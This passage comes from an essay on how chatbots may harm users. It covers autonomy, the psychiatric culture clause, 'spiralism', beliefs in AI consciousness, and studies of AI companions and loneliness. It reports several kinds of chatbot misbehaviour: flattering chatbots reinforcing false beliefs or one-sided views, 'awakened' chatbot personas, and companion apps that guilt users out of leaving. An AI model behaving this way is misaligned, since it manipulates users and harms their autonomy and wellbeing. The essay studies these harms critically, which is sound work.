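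The higher approval ratings mentioned earlier come from conversations that users marked thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was also above average when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, but below average when there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values. Approval therefore seems to fall when people notice that something has gone wrong, and it is hard for people to notice that a belief they hold is false.

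The study could not follow people from one conversation to the next, so its figures would have missed both later regret and a slow change like Ingrid's. The regret it did find is also hard to interpret, because many of these messages led to rejection or a quarrel, and people often disown a message that went badly. Someone who sent an equally uncharacteristic message and got a loving reply might have felt that Claude had helped them say what they really meant.

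### Are there authentic values to find?

The study's definition assumes that people have values that their judgements can fit or conflict with. Sharma and colleagues say that each person must discover their values for themselves, an idea they connect with the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. The assumption makes sense in the case of a man who cares about honesty but lets a chatbot write a deceitful message for him. The message conflicts with something he already cares about, so we needn't suppose that he has a hidden true self.

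The definition works less well when the values themselves change. Ingrid's judgement that independence comes first is inauthentic by her old values and authentic by her new ones. The definition doesn't specify which set to use, so the conflict between her earlier and later selves returns.

People may also create some of their values instead of discovering them. Graff draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that committing to a project gives a person reasons she didn't have before. Alice might take up French because she vaguely feels it would be a good idea, and only then come to care about it. There may have been no earlier fact about whether she was really a linguist or a dancer. A chatbot that suggested French would have helped to create an authentic value without overriding an existing one. Diana Meyers similarly describes the authentic self as something that keeps developing as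 people use the skills of self-discovery, self-definition and self-direction. On her account, we should ask whether the chatbot strengthened those skills or did the work for the user.

### Colin and Ingrid

Colin's new belief about the moon landings is his own on almost any of these accounts. He changed his mind because of accurate evidence, he can check that evidence without the chatbot, and he could have ended the conversation at any time. He might be annoyed to learn that the chatbot's developers had trained it to argue against conspiracy theories. But this wouldn't give him a reason to think the landings were fake, and on reflection he would probably keep his new belief.

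Colin's feeling that good arguments convinced him is not enough to show that the belief is his own. In the experiments on conspiracy beliefs, people whom a chatbot had misled also thought its arguments were strong. Colin differs from them because his evidence would hold up under an independent check. A relational account gives some reason for concern, because the friends he argued with were all on the forum and he may now have nobody to think with. That could leave him lonely, but it doesn't make the belief any less his.

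We can't judge Ingrid's case from her approval alone, because it also depends on what happened in her chats. Two very different versions of them could have left her putting independence first and glad that she does. In one, the chatbot asked what she admired about her parents, set out the case for duty as well as it could, and suggested talking to her sister. In the other, it agreed with every complaint about her family and described each of their requests for help as an attempt to control her.

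The first Ingrid's values are as much her own as most people's are. The second Ingrid may have drawn sensible conclusions from a one-sided picture of her family. Someone could test how much her new values depend on that picture by asking her to make the best case for her old ones, or by seeing what she does when her father falls ill. If she can consider helping him without treating it as a defeat, she is still weighing reasons. Otherwise, the chats may have made her less able to weigh them.

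The same questions apply to Ingrid's old values. Her parents and church shaped her when she was too young to object, and she may never have heard a good case for independence. If she used to resemble the deferential wife, even the first version of the chats could have made her more autonomous. An outsider who examines only her new values will therefore be biased towards whatever influence came first.

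Knowing whether a change undermined someone's autonomy doesn't settle whether it harmed them, since manipulation can wrong people without leaving them worse off. But if governing one's own life is good in itself, as some objective-list theories of wellbeing hold, losing that ability is a harm even when everything else improves.

### Are good reasons, disclosure and freedom to leave enough?

A simpler rule might be that an influence is acceptable if it works by giving good reasons, the person knows who is influencing them and why, and they are free to leave. This rule would allow Colin's chatbot but not Elsa's cult. It would also rule out the persuasion experiment in which a chatbot secretly argued against people's moral judgements, at least until the researchers explained what they had done.

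Good reasons can still mislead if someone presents them selectively. A chatbot could give Ingrid only accounts, all of them true, of people who flourished after breaking with their families. Good reasons can also come at the wrong moment. Graff imagines a man who has chosen, after long thought, to give a limited sum to a wildlife charity. An acquaintance who knows this then vividly describes starving children to him. The children's hunger is an excellent reason to give, but the acquaintance is making it harder for him to keep to a decision he made carefully.

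Disclosure helps people who can use the information. Ingrid can't tell from a notice like "this chatbot tends to agree with you" which of the chatbot's remarks about her mother to doubt, and the experiment with warning labels suggests that such notices may not reduce a flattering chatbot's influence. Seeing the same question argued from the other side would help her more.

Freedom to leave matters most at the beginning. Most visitors to the Unification Church's workshops left. But a successful influence may remove the wish to leave, and people who have given up their other friendships have less to go back to. Owen was free to close his laptop at any time during the three weeks he spent on his theory of gravity, but he kept going because he had come to believe he was on the verge of a great discovery.

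The rule is therefore a reasonable minimum for a single conversation, but less adequate for influence that lasts for months. In that case, people also need regular contact with someone who disagrees, and chances to reconsider away from the source of the influence. A developer can provide some of this, for example by having the chatbot argue against itself or suggest a break, but it can't provide a sister who remembers what Ingrid used to care about and is willing to argue with her.

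## Can a community's shared norms decide what counts as harm?

Ingrid's sister can argue with her partly because they grew up with the same ideas about what children owe their parents. The shared-norms test treats a breach of such common standards as a harm. Psychiatrists have long used a similar rule to decide which strange beliefs not to treat as signs of illness. The test is attractive in practice because it is easier to find out what a community accepts than to identify a failed mental mechanism or a person's true values. But Ingrid's church would say that the chats harmed her and her feminist friends would say that they didn't, so someone has to choose which community's norms apply.

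### The culture clause

The DSM defines a delusion partly by what other people believe. Its definition, which the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* quotes in full, says that a delusion is a false belief held "despite what almost everyone else believes" and "not one ordinarily accepted by other members of the person's culture or subculture". The second condition, the culture clause, excludes articles of religious faith, for example.

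A comparison in Ross and McKay's *Why is belief in God not a delusion?* (2017) shows the clause's purpose. A man believes he has two heads, one of which belongs to his late wife's gynaecologist. A Christian woman believes that Jesus was born to a virgin and that she drinks his blood every Sunday. Both people's beliefs conflict with biology, but only the man's would lead a doctor to suspect a delusion. Without the clause, psychiatrists who applied the definition literally might have to diagnose much of humanity as delusional.

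The clause prompts doctors to ask what is normal where the patient comes from. *Is belief in God a delusion?*, a Live Science article by McKay and Ross, describes a young Bengali woman in Australia who believed that a jinn, an invisible spirit, had possessed her husband. Such beliefs are widespread in some Muslim communities, and a Muslim Bengali caseworker advised her psychiatrists on how her culture might explain what they saw. A patient whose belief is accepted in their community can still be ill, so doctors also look for other signs of disorder and ask whether the patient is coping.

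The clause can only exempt a belief from being a delusion. A belief that nobody shares must still meet the rest of the definition to count as one. The shared-norms test of harm not only treats what the community accepts as harmless, but also counts what it rejects as harmful.

### Should it matter that others share a belief?

One argument for the clause is that people learn shared beliefs by normal means. The Uduk, who live near the border between Sudan and Ethiopia, told the anthropologist Wendy James that ebony trees can overhear conversations. The philosopher Dominic Murphy describes Ed, a homeless man who heard a tree recommend a park to sleep in. When the sprinklers drenched him, he heard the tree apologise and explain that trees like water. An Uduk child learns about ebony trees from trusted adults, which is how children everywhere learn most things. Nobody taught Ed that trees talk,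 so there is more reason to suspect that something is wrong with his mind. Garvey (1999), in *Adolf Grünbaum on religious delusions*, argues similarly that many people believe in God for purely cultural reasons, and therefore not because of irrational psychological motives.

People can also unlearn what they learned from others, as many former members of the Unification Church did. And people who share unusual beliefs can often live ordinary lives. Emmanuelle Peters and colleagues compared Hare Krishnas and Druids with psychiatric inpatients who had delusions. The religious groups endorsed about as many delusion-like beliefs as the patients did, but were much less distressed and preoccupied by them.

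Critics reply that the clause has no theory behind it. It isn't clear why the popularity of a belief should change what kind of mental state it is, and the clause makes group delusions impossible by definition. It also has the odd result that the founder of a religion may count as deluded until enough followers arrive. Ross and McKay want a theory of belief that takes account of culture without ruling out group delusions. In *Religion and delusion*, McKay and Ross still defend the clause as clinically valuable. This is consistent, because a rule can help doctors avoid mistakes without explaining what a delusion is.

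Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett (2024), in *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions*, challenge the usual contrast between conspiracy theories and delusions on a single theme, such as the belief that an impostor has replaced one's wife. They argue that the greater social support for conspiracy theories doesn't justify calling only the delusions pathological. They propose treating neither as a disorder of belief.

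The internet has made the clause harder to apply, because people with very unusual beliefs can now find one another. *'Mind Control' Experiences on the Internet* (Bell, Maiden and colleagues, 2006) studied web pages whose writers reported that others were controlling their minds. Three psychiatrists independently judged the accounts to describe delusions, yet the links between the pages formed a social network like those of other communities. Did the writers stop being deluded when they found each other? *Internet mind control and the diagnosis of delusions* (Mind Hacks, 2006), a blog post from the same research group, adds that the researchers chose accounts that resembled psychosis, so the wider "mind control" community is not necessarily psychotic.

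If people join a network because they already hold a belief, the network did not give them that belief. The argument from normal learning therefore suggests that their joining is no evidence that they acquired the belief in an ordinary way.

None of these arguments shows that shared beliefs are harmless. In April 2020, some churchgoers in Ohio ignored warnings not to gather because they thought their religion made them immune to COVID-19. They may have learned this belief in a normal way, but acting on it could still have killed them. At most, the clause helps to decide whether a person is ill.

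### A thousand people, one belief or a thousand

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who surveyed his readers about AI psychosis, raises a puzzle about the culture clause. QAnon is a conspiracy theory that spread through social media. In its most common version, powerful liberals abuse children to extract an immortality serum from their blood. Psychiatrists did not invent a diagnosis of "social media psychosis" for its followers, and the culture clause exempts them because they share the belief. But if chatbots lead a thousand people to a thousand different beliefs, each as strange as QAnon, the clause exempts none of them. Alexander asks whether this is "a meaningful difference, or an accounting convention".

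The puzzle is slightly overstated, since Harold isn't deluded even though no one else shares his theory. But if he dismissed every objection, he could meet the definition of delusion, while an equally stubborn QAnon follower could not.

There is a good case that the difference is real. Most people believe what their friends believe, so a strange idea can spread among mentally healthy people. A doctor can therefore learn little about someone's mind from their belief in QAnon. A shared belief is also public, so a journalist can rebut QAnon once for all its followers, but nobody will rebut Harold's theory unless he shows it to someone. QAnon's followers also have each other for company.

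A hypothetical example shows the case for bookkeeping. Two sisters believe that a secret society designed the calendar to control people's moods. One got the idea from a busy online forum and the other from a chatbot. They are equally certain, sleep equally well and dismiss the same objections, but the clause exempts only the sister who used the forum. If 999 strangers turned out to have reached the same theory with their own chatbots, the other sister might become exempt too, although nothing about her had changed. The chatbot may have persuaded her the same way the forum persuaded her sister, by supplying the agreement that people usually get from friends. Alexander suspects that some chatbot cases work like this.

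The number of people who hold a belief can't matter in itself. It used to be a useful clue to how someone came to hold the belief, because a conviction that nobody shared had usually developed in the believer's own mind. Now a chatbot can help a healthy person build a belief that no other human holds. Being the only person who believes something is therefore weaker evidence of illness than it used to be, and it was never direct evidence of harm.

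### Can a chatbot be a community?

Alexander also wonders about a case where the thousand believers are "you and your 999 ChatGPT instances". An instance is one running copy of a model, such as the one that answers in a new chat.

Copies are poor witnesses. Suppose Harold opens 100 new chats and asks each one whether his theory is right, and that the chatbot says yes to 95% of correct theories and 90% of false ones. By Bayes' rule, one yes multiplies the odds that he is right by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which is almost worthless. If Harold mistook 100 yeses for independent opinions, he would calculate:

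(0.95 ÷ 0.90)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 223

He would think his odds had risen more than two-hundredfold. But all the chats use the same model, so if one answer is favorable to his theory, the other 99 probably will be too, and they add very little evidence.

Human communities aren't fully independent either, since a whole congregation may have learned its beliefs from one preacher. But its members also share parts of each other's lives. They notice when someone loses weight or stops coming, they may need that person's help, and they suffer if a shared belief turns out to be dangerous. McKay and Ross point out that beliefs help people secure trust and cooperation within a group. Owen's chatbot has access only to what he types or it can look up, and it loses nothing if he leaves his job.

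AI agents, programs that carry out tasks as well as produce text, now exchange messages in something that looks like a society. Moltbook, a social network for agents, opened in January 2026. Within four days it had 1.5 million registered accounts and nearly 14,000 topic groups, according to New Humanist's *Artificial intelligence agents seem to have created their own religion, Crustafarianism*. The people who set up these agents can give them a type of personality (NPR, 2026). If agents' posts counted as a subculture, Owen could exempt himself by setting up a few hundred agents to praise his theory.

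A chatbot can still pass on a human community's beliefs. Someone who learned Catholic doctrine from a chatbot would hold ordinary Catholic beliefs, because millions of Catholics hold them too and can discuss them with the learner.

### Spiralism

In 2025, people with similar AI-assisted beliefs found one another. For the main early report, *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez read hundreds and possibly thousands of Reddit accounts. From early April 2025, users, mostly of GPT-4o, began to report that their chatbots had "awakened". The chatbots took names and wrote about spirals, recursion and their own consciousness, and many users posted these texts for them. Some users also shared "seeds", which are prompts that bring out similar characters in other people's chats, and set up forums and Discord servers. Lopez named the quasi-religious ideas in the texts Spiralism. She found that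 psychosis was the exception, but judged most cases harmful, mainly because the chatbots reinforced false beliefs.

Later reports drew heavily on Lopez's work, so they don't independently confirm her numbers, though Rolling Stone did correspond with at least one user for its November 2025 article, *This Spiral-Obsessed AI 'Cult' Spreads Mystical Delusions Through Chatbots*. He had written on his Reddit profile that he was there "to remind, to awaken". In March 2026, Lopez wrote in CivAI's *Parasitic AI* that about 30% of cases had led to a project such as a website or a manifesto, and that about half of the accounts she followed had stopped posting about spirals after OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), which summarises a report by The Verge, gives her estimate of about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025 and notes that the number is uncertain.

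Probably few of these people got their beliefs from a community. Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases. Her evidence is that users were upset to find "their" insights elsewhere and assumed someone had stolen them. She also got similar text from a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before spiralism took off. The believers apparently reached similar ideas because they had talked to similar software.

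Some then joined groups, but a group may offer little outside judgement if chatbots write most of its posts. Brinsa (2026) adds in *A Religion With No Church* that many spiralist accounts attracted little or no response. Other AI-centred groups are more like traditional religions. In *Spiralware*, the psychiatrist Tom Pollak describes how followers of the entrepreneur Robert Edward Grant travel together to places such as Stonehenge, where they consult his AI, The Architect, on a phone. The clause might exempt one of these followers but not a man who posts the same ideas on a forum where nobody replies. Pollak thinks much of this wider activity may be harmless or even valuable, but he worries about apps that present the AI as the user's own "higher self", because people may find its advice harder to reject.

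One reader objected that Lopez had described spiralism as if it were an infection. The reader argued that this was as unhelpful as describing Christianity without saying what Christians believe. If users sincerely thought they were helping a conscious being in trouble, posting its messages was misguided altruism. Lopez agreed that many users had good motives but replied that this didn't show the relationship was good for them. Giving up sleep and friends for the cause would harm even someone who sincerely believed in it.

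### Believing that AI is conscious

If AI systems might be conscious, the users' altruism is easier to understand. In a study published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 Americans and found that 67% thought there was at least some possibility that ChatGPT had conscious experiences. People who used ChatGPT more were more likely to think so, though thinking it possible is much weaker than believing it.

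Experts disagree about how likely AI systems are to be conscious, now or in the near future. In a 2024 survey by Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 1% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist that year and a 25% chance that they would exist by 2034. The median estimates from 838 members of the American public were 5% and 30%. In 2023, the philosopher David Chalmers put the chance that the language models of the time were conscious below 10%, but thought the chance for their successors within a decade might well be 20% or more. The neuroscientist Anil Seth is more sceptical because he thinks consciousness may depend on being alive.

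The shared-norms test therefore gives no grounds for condemning someone merely for thinking that AI may be conscious, because there is no consensus on the question. *AI Craziness Notes*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, separates this view from the belief that one particular chatbot has been awakened, which he finds much more worrying. The second belief needs extra evidence, because an ordinary conversation doesn't retrain the underlying model, which serves millions of other people, and a seed prompt can produce much the same declarations for a stranger. The belief also tends to give the user a special role.

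William James distinguished institutional religion from personal religion. A church that teaches that God speaks to people may still doubt a member who says God has chosen him to lead an army. Similarly, even if most people came to think that AI was conscious, they could still worry about a man who believed a chatbot had chosen him.

Believing that a chatbot has awakened isn't always a sign of illness, though. Lopez herself thinks that the character in a chat, not the underlying model, might have goals and perhaps some small claim to personhood. A user who holds a similar view and remains open to evidence may be speculating. The case of the engineer Blake Lemoine is harder to classify. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) recalls that he claimed in 2022 that LaMDA, a Google model he was testing, was conscious, and that he had been teaching it to meditate. Google fired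 him, and he alleged religious discrimination. His claim concerned a particular model, but he made it publicly, where other engineers could dispute it.

### When the community is wrong

Communities have sometimes used medical language to defend terrible norms. In 1851, the American physician Samuel Cartwright proposed a disease called drapetomania, which supposedly made enslaved people run away. He recommended whipping to prevent it. Enslaved people who fled broke slaveholders' norms, but the harm they suffered came from slavery.

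Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed some political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", a supposed form of the illness so mild that a patient could seem normal. Wanting to reform society could count as a symptom. In 1969, after General Petro Grigorenko had campaigned for the rights of the Crimean Tatars, a panel of psychiatrists in Tashkent found him sane. A second panel, in Moscow, declared him mentally ill, and the authorities confined him for years. American psychiatrists who examined him after he left the Soviet Union found no mental illness.

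A defender of shared norms can reply that these were the norms of people in power, not of the whole community. Enslaved people would have judged escape differently, and Grigorenko had friends who shared his views. On this view, the culture clause protects against such abuse. But it doesn't protect the first person to object to an injustice, because that person has no subculture, and someone still has to decide whose agreement counts. Real agreement can also be mistaken, as it was when psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a disorder.

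### When AI changes the community

More than a billion people now use AI, so it can also change the norms by which they judge its effects. Suppose that 30% of adults today consider an AI partner an ordinary choice, and that 70% do in ten years, partly because of what chatbots have told them. By the shared-norms test, Tessa's relationship would count as a harm today but not in ten years, even if nothing in her life had changed.

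The persuasion experiments don't show that such a shift is happening, and the effects of a single political conversation mostly fade within months. But a widely used model that leans slightly in one direction can push hundreds of millions of people the same way again and again, whereas people usually hear conflicting opinions from friends, newspapers and churches, whose influences partly cancel out. TechRepublic mentions research in which AI assistants made users' writing and perspectives more similar.

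Flattering chatbots could have the opposite effect and make people's beliefs diverge, because they tend to tell each user they are right. If many people each came to believe their own theory of gravity, for example, society would have fewer "ordinarily accepted" beliefs to judge anyone by.

Developers' choices can also influence what people believe about an open question, such as whether AI is conscious. SpiralBench tests how far models encourage delusions, and Mowshowitz notes that it automatically counts claims that AI is conscious as risky, harmful or delusional. A developer who trained a model to score well on it might produce a chatbot that denied AI consciousness to everyone who asked. If the public came to agree, that agreement would be partly the result of the test. Some spiralists are trying to influence future models in the opposite direction by publishing manifestos that they hope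 developers will use as training data.

Printing and television changed people's norms too, often for the better, so a change in consensus isn't bad in itself. But a sufficiently persuasive AI would pass any test based on the consensus it had produced, just as a thorough enough manipulator could win Ingrid's approval. Using the norms of 2022, before chatbots became popular, would avoid this problem but preserve the mistakes of 2022. To decide which changes to accept, we would have to ask whether people had good reasons for them and whether their lives had improved, and these questions belong to the autonomy and wellbeing tests.

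### Using norms as evidence

The defender can retreat to the more modest claim that a breach of shared norms is evidence of harm but doesn't make something harmful. How good the evidence is depends on who objects. Suppose that, before hearing anyone's opinion, we think a change is as likely to be harmful as not.

| Who objects | Share of harmful changes they object to | Share of harmless changes they object to | Odds of harm after they object |
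|---|---|---|---|
| Close friends who judge carefully | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 |
| Neighbours who dislike anything unfamiliar | 80% | 70% | 8 to 7 |
| People who object whatever the effects | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why Cartwright's diagnosis was worthless as evidence. Slaveholders had reason to object to every escape, no matter how much better off the escaped person was. Norms are most informative when the people who hold them have seen similar changes before, know the person concerned and don't gain from the verdict. They also need to have formed their opinions without the AI being judged. Few communities have long experience of AI companions or of theories written with chatbots, so their first reactions deserve less weight than the judgment of a family that has lived with a relative's drinking for years.

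Breaking a community's norms can ruin someone's life through disgrace, but the harm is that they lose friends, work or peace of mind, and the community itself may cause those losses. CivAI quotes a user with depression who withdrew after other people on a ChatGPT forum bullied them, and who now talks almost only to AI. If we took that isolation as proof that the forum was right about the user, we would be blaming the chatbot for something the forum helped to cause.

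Owen's workmates would be better witnesses if they described what they had seen before deciding that he was strange. Their reports that he had stopped eating lunch and had twice fallen asleep at a building site would be useful evidence, whatever they thought of his ideas about physics.

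## When is an attachment to an AI harmful?

If Tessa's friends find her AI partner strange, that is weak evidence of harm unless they have seen her life get worse. Researchers have begun to collect better evidence by measuring chatbot users' loneliness, contact with other people and distress at parting from the AI. The results seem to conflict, since some studies find that AI companions relieve loneliness and others link them to greater loneliness.

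### From confiding to romance

Surveys mostly measure how many people confide in AI, but someone who tells ChatGPT about a bad day isn't necessarily attached to it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. Eight per cent did so weekly and 4% daily, far more often with general assistants such as ChatGPT than with companion apps.

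*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 52% of American teenagers talk to AI companions at least a few times a month. But *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which only 12% used them for emotional or mental health support.

Romance is uncommon even on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked the app's users to describe their relationship with chatbots in their own words. Of the 331 who were still using chatbots about a year after a first survey, 42.3% described a supportive companion, 40.5% a tool or assistant, 7.3% an adviser and 3.6% a romantic or intimate partner. Tessa is unusual even among people who use such apps.

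### Grief when a companion changes

In early 2023, the company Luka removed erotic role-play and some other features from its Replika companions. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) reports that some users felt they had lost their best friend, and one said it was as if their partner had "got a lobotomy". *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) reports that moderators of Replika forums were worried enough to post suicide prevention information. Users made similar protests when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, and the company soon restored the model for paying subscribers.

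Such grief shows that the attachments were strong, but not that they were bad for people. People also grieve for spouses and dogs, and few of them wish they had never loved them. A man who had three good years with his AI companion and then two terrible months may still be better off than if he had never had it. Those two months are a harm, but the company's decision caused them.

Still, attachment to a commercial AI carries an unusual risk because the user also relies on the company that makes it. The company can change thousands of people's AI partners overnight for business reasons, and the users have no say.

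### Does a companion make people less lonely?

In the comparison mentioned earlier, from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as a human stranger did. Fifteen minutes with the companion lowered loneliness from 33.5 to 26.8 on a 100-point scale, and the same time with a stranger lowered it from 38.4 to 31.3. People who sat alone doing nothing became lonelier.

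In a longer experiment, 314 people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Each chat lowered loneliness by about 6 points on average. Loneliness also fell gradually in both groups over the week, perhaps because the daily questions made people feel cared for. So the companion gave relief each day, but there was no sign that the relief built up.

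*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person received one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or free choice). On average, people were slightly less lonely by the end of the trial but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

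The people who talked to ChatGPT longest each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than the others, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start. This is the trial's most worrying result, but it doesn't show that long chats cause loneliness. The researchers randomly assigned the format and topic of the chats, but participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month might have talked more.

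Studies that last a year have the same problem. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure, when people felt less connected, they later used chatbots more, but using them more did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The researchers urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

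Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users suggests how such an effect might arise. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The researchers estimate the size of this path by multiplying its two links, measured in standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's scores vary):

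−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The association is very small. The same survey measured both chatbot use and time with others, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were already seeing less of their friends. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned.

The best evidence that AI can reduce human contact comes from people who weren't looking for companionship. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. A random half stopped for two weeks and the rest for one day. Those who stopped for longer saw more people in person, and their loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more than the others' did. Their mood and general wellbeing didn't change detectably. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have put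 to an AI.

Participants knew that they had given up AI, which may have encouraged some to be more sociable or to report that they were. But 84% of them had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. If the worry is losing contact with people, someone who asks a chatbot for help with every spreadsheet may have as much reason for concern as Tessa.

### Wanting a companion more and liking it less

Kirk and colleagues tested whether an AI's behaviour makes people attached to it. They adjusted a model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in building a relationship. Each of 2,028 adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about their own lives or about British politics.

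| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold ones (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was in the first conversation | 11 higher |
| How engaging it was in the twentieth | 4 higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended, asked each week | 6 higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 6 higher |

Over the month, people came to like the warm versions less and the cold ones more. Yet their sadness at parting grew with both, and faster with the warm versions. After four weeks, the two groups did not differ detectably in emotional health or in loneliness and social connection.

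The researchers interpret this using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. A smoker may crave cigarettes that she no longer enjoys. In the trial, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who discussed personal topics with a warm version instead of politics with a cold one.

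The researchers call this figure the "number needed to harm", a term from medicine, but the pattern it counts isn't harm in the sense used here, because people could show it without being worse off. The researchers also measured wanting by how sad people were to part with the AI, and this sadness rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose it. Someone can be sorry that a pleasant routine is ending without craving it. Since every participant was sorted into one of four patterns, some of the 23% may have changed very little.

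People who talked to the AI about their own lives ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who talked to it about politics. Compared with people in a separate trial who had talked to the AI only once, the politics group did better and the personal group did no worse. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal conversations may have been a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm.

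### Why the results can all be right

The studies that find relief mostly measure loneliness straight after a chat. The less encouraging ones look at whole weeks or months, in which a chat can also take the place of something else. Invented numbers for Tessa show how both results could be true. Suppose she talks to her partner for two hours every evening, and her loneliness is 6 points lower during those hours. But she has stopped having dinner with a friend on Thursdays, which makes her 1 point lonelier for the rest of her waking hours. If she is awake for 16 hours a day, her week looks like this:

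relief: 6 points × 14 hours = 84

cost: 1 point × 98 hours = 98

Each conversation relieves Tessa's loneliness, but over the whole week she is slightly lonelier. If she hadn't given up anything to talk to her partner, she would have had that relief without becoming lonelier overall.

People with few friends may not be the ones who benefit most from companions. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with small social networks who seek emotional support from companions. People in distress may be more likely to seek this support, or the support may keep people from looking for friends. Research cited in *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) suggests that the effects also differ with age, attachment style and patterns of use. We therefore can't judge Tessa's case from an average result.

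### Is a strong attachment an addiction?

Some researchers think that people can become addicted to chatbots. They often use a list by the psychologist Mark Griffiths, who identified six components of behavioural addiction:

- The activity dominates the person's thoughts.
- The person uses it to change their mood.
- They need more and more of it.
- They feel bad when they can't do it.
- It conflicts with the rest of their life.
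- They try to cut down and fail.

*People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) objects to the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". Researchers had already published at least four questionnaires to measure it, all modelled on the criteria for drug and alcohol problems. The paper argues that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of bad consequences, loss of control, distress and trouble functioning in daily life, which studies of chatbots had not provided. It warns that the label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of a useful tool.

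In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 334 Reddit posts and comments about compulsive chatbot use. They distinguish people addicted to role-play, to a companion, or to an endless pursuit of information. Some described repeated relapses and conflict with the rest of their lives. These posts are evidence that some people feel unable to stop. They can't show how many, because the researchers searched for posts about addiction, and they can't confirm how badly the writers' lives had suffered.

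New love would also score highly on Griffiths's list. People who have just fallen in love think about each other constantly, can't bear to be apart and neglect their friends. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether this makes love an addiction. On a narrow view, only extreme and destructive forms of love qualify, such as an obsession with someone who has repeatedly asked to be left alone. On a broad view, all romantic attachment is a mild addiction, since it draws on the same reward systems in the brain as drugs. In 2017, the philosopher Brian Earp and colleagues argued that decisions about treatment should depend on whether the love is harming the person, whichever view is right.

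The same advice makes sense for AI partners. If the broad view is right, Tessa may be addicted to her partner, but so are most happily married people. If the narrow view is right, we can't call her attachment an addiction until we know that it is damaging her life, so we can't use that label as evidence of damage.

Some users and sexologists see talk of addiction as a repeat of older prejudice. In 2017, the philosopher Neil McArthur and the sex therapist Markie Twist wrote about "digisexuals", people whose sexual identity centres on technology. They urged therapists not to stigmatise digisexuals as earlier generations had stigmatised gay people.

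The comparison is a good reason not to assume that a relationship is harmful because it seems strange. But a gay man's partner is a person who can love him back and isn't owned by a company. Critics can object to AI relationships on those grounds without objecting to anyone's sexuality.

### Exploiting loneliness

Muldoon and Parke argue that makers of companion apps have an incentive to prolong the loneliness they promise to relieve, because lonely customers keep paying. They call this the "engagement-wellbeing paradox". They describe Replika advertisements aimed at lonely men and at people who had suffered childhood trauma. Some users also received voice messages from their companions that they had to pay to hear, with a note that sending one felt "a bit intimate".

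Tessa could reply that dentists make money from toothache and nobody thinks worse of them. The comparison works as long as the app helps her, but it fails if the company can prolong her loneliness. A dentist who prolonged toothaches would soon lose patients, whereas a lonely customer may not notice that the app is keeping her lonely.

How the company makes money matters too. If Tessa pays a fixed monthly fee, the company earns nothing extra when she talks for another hour, though it gains if she can't bring herself to cancel. If it sold advertising, every extra hour could bring in money. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate that companion apps earn about 3 US cents per hour of use from subscriptions, and could earn five times as much with advertising.

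They say they are describing how these products generally work, and that not every user suffers. Their argument is therefore a reason to distrust the company, but it doesn't show that Tessa is worse off. She might be better off and still have been wronged, if the company took advantage of her loneliness.

### Harmful design

Knox and colleagues look for harm in particular features of AI companions, such as the lack of a natural end to the relationship. They quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to her, and wrote, "I want to be sure she's ok." Other users have felt guilty about deleting an account, and some companions have said they were hurt or afraid at the prospect. Shen and colleagues quote a message that Character.AI showed people about to delete their accounts, warning that they would lose "the love that we shared".

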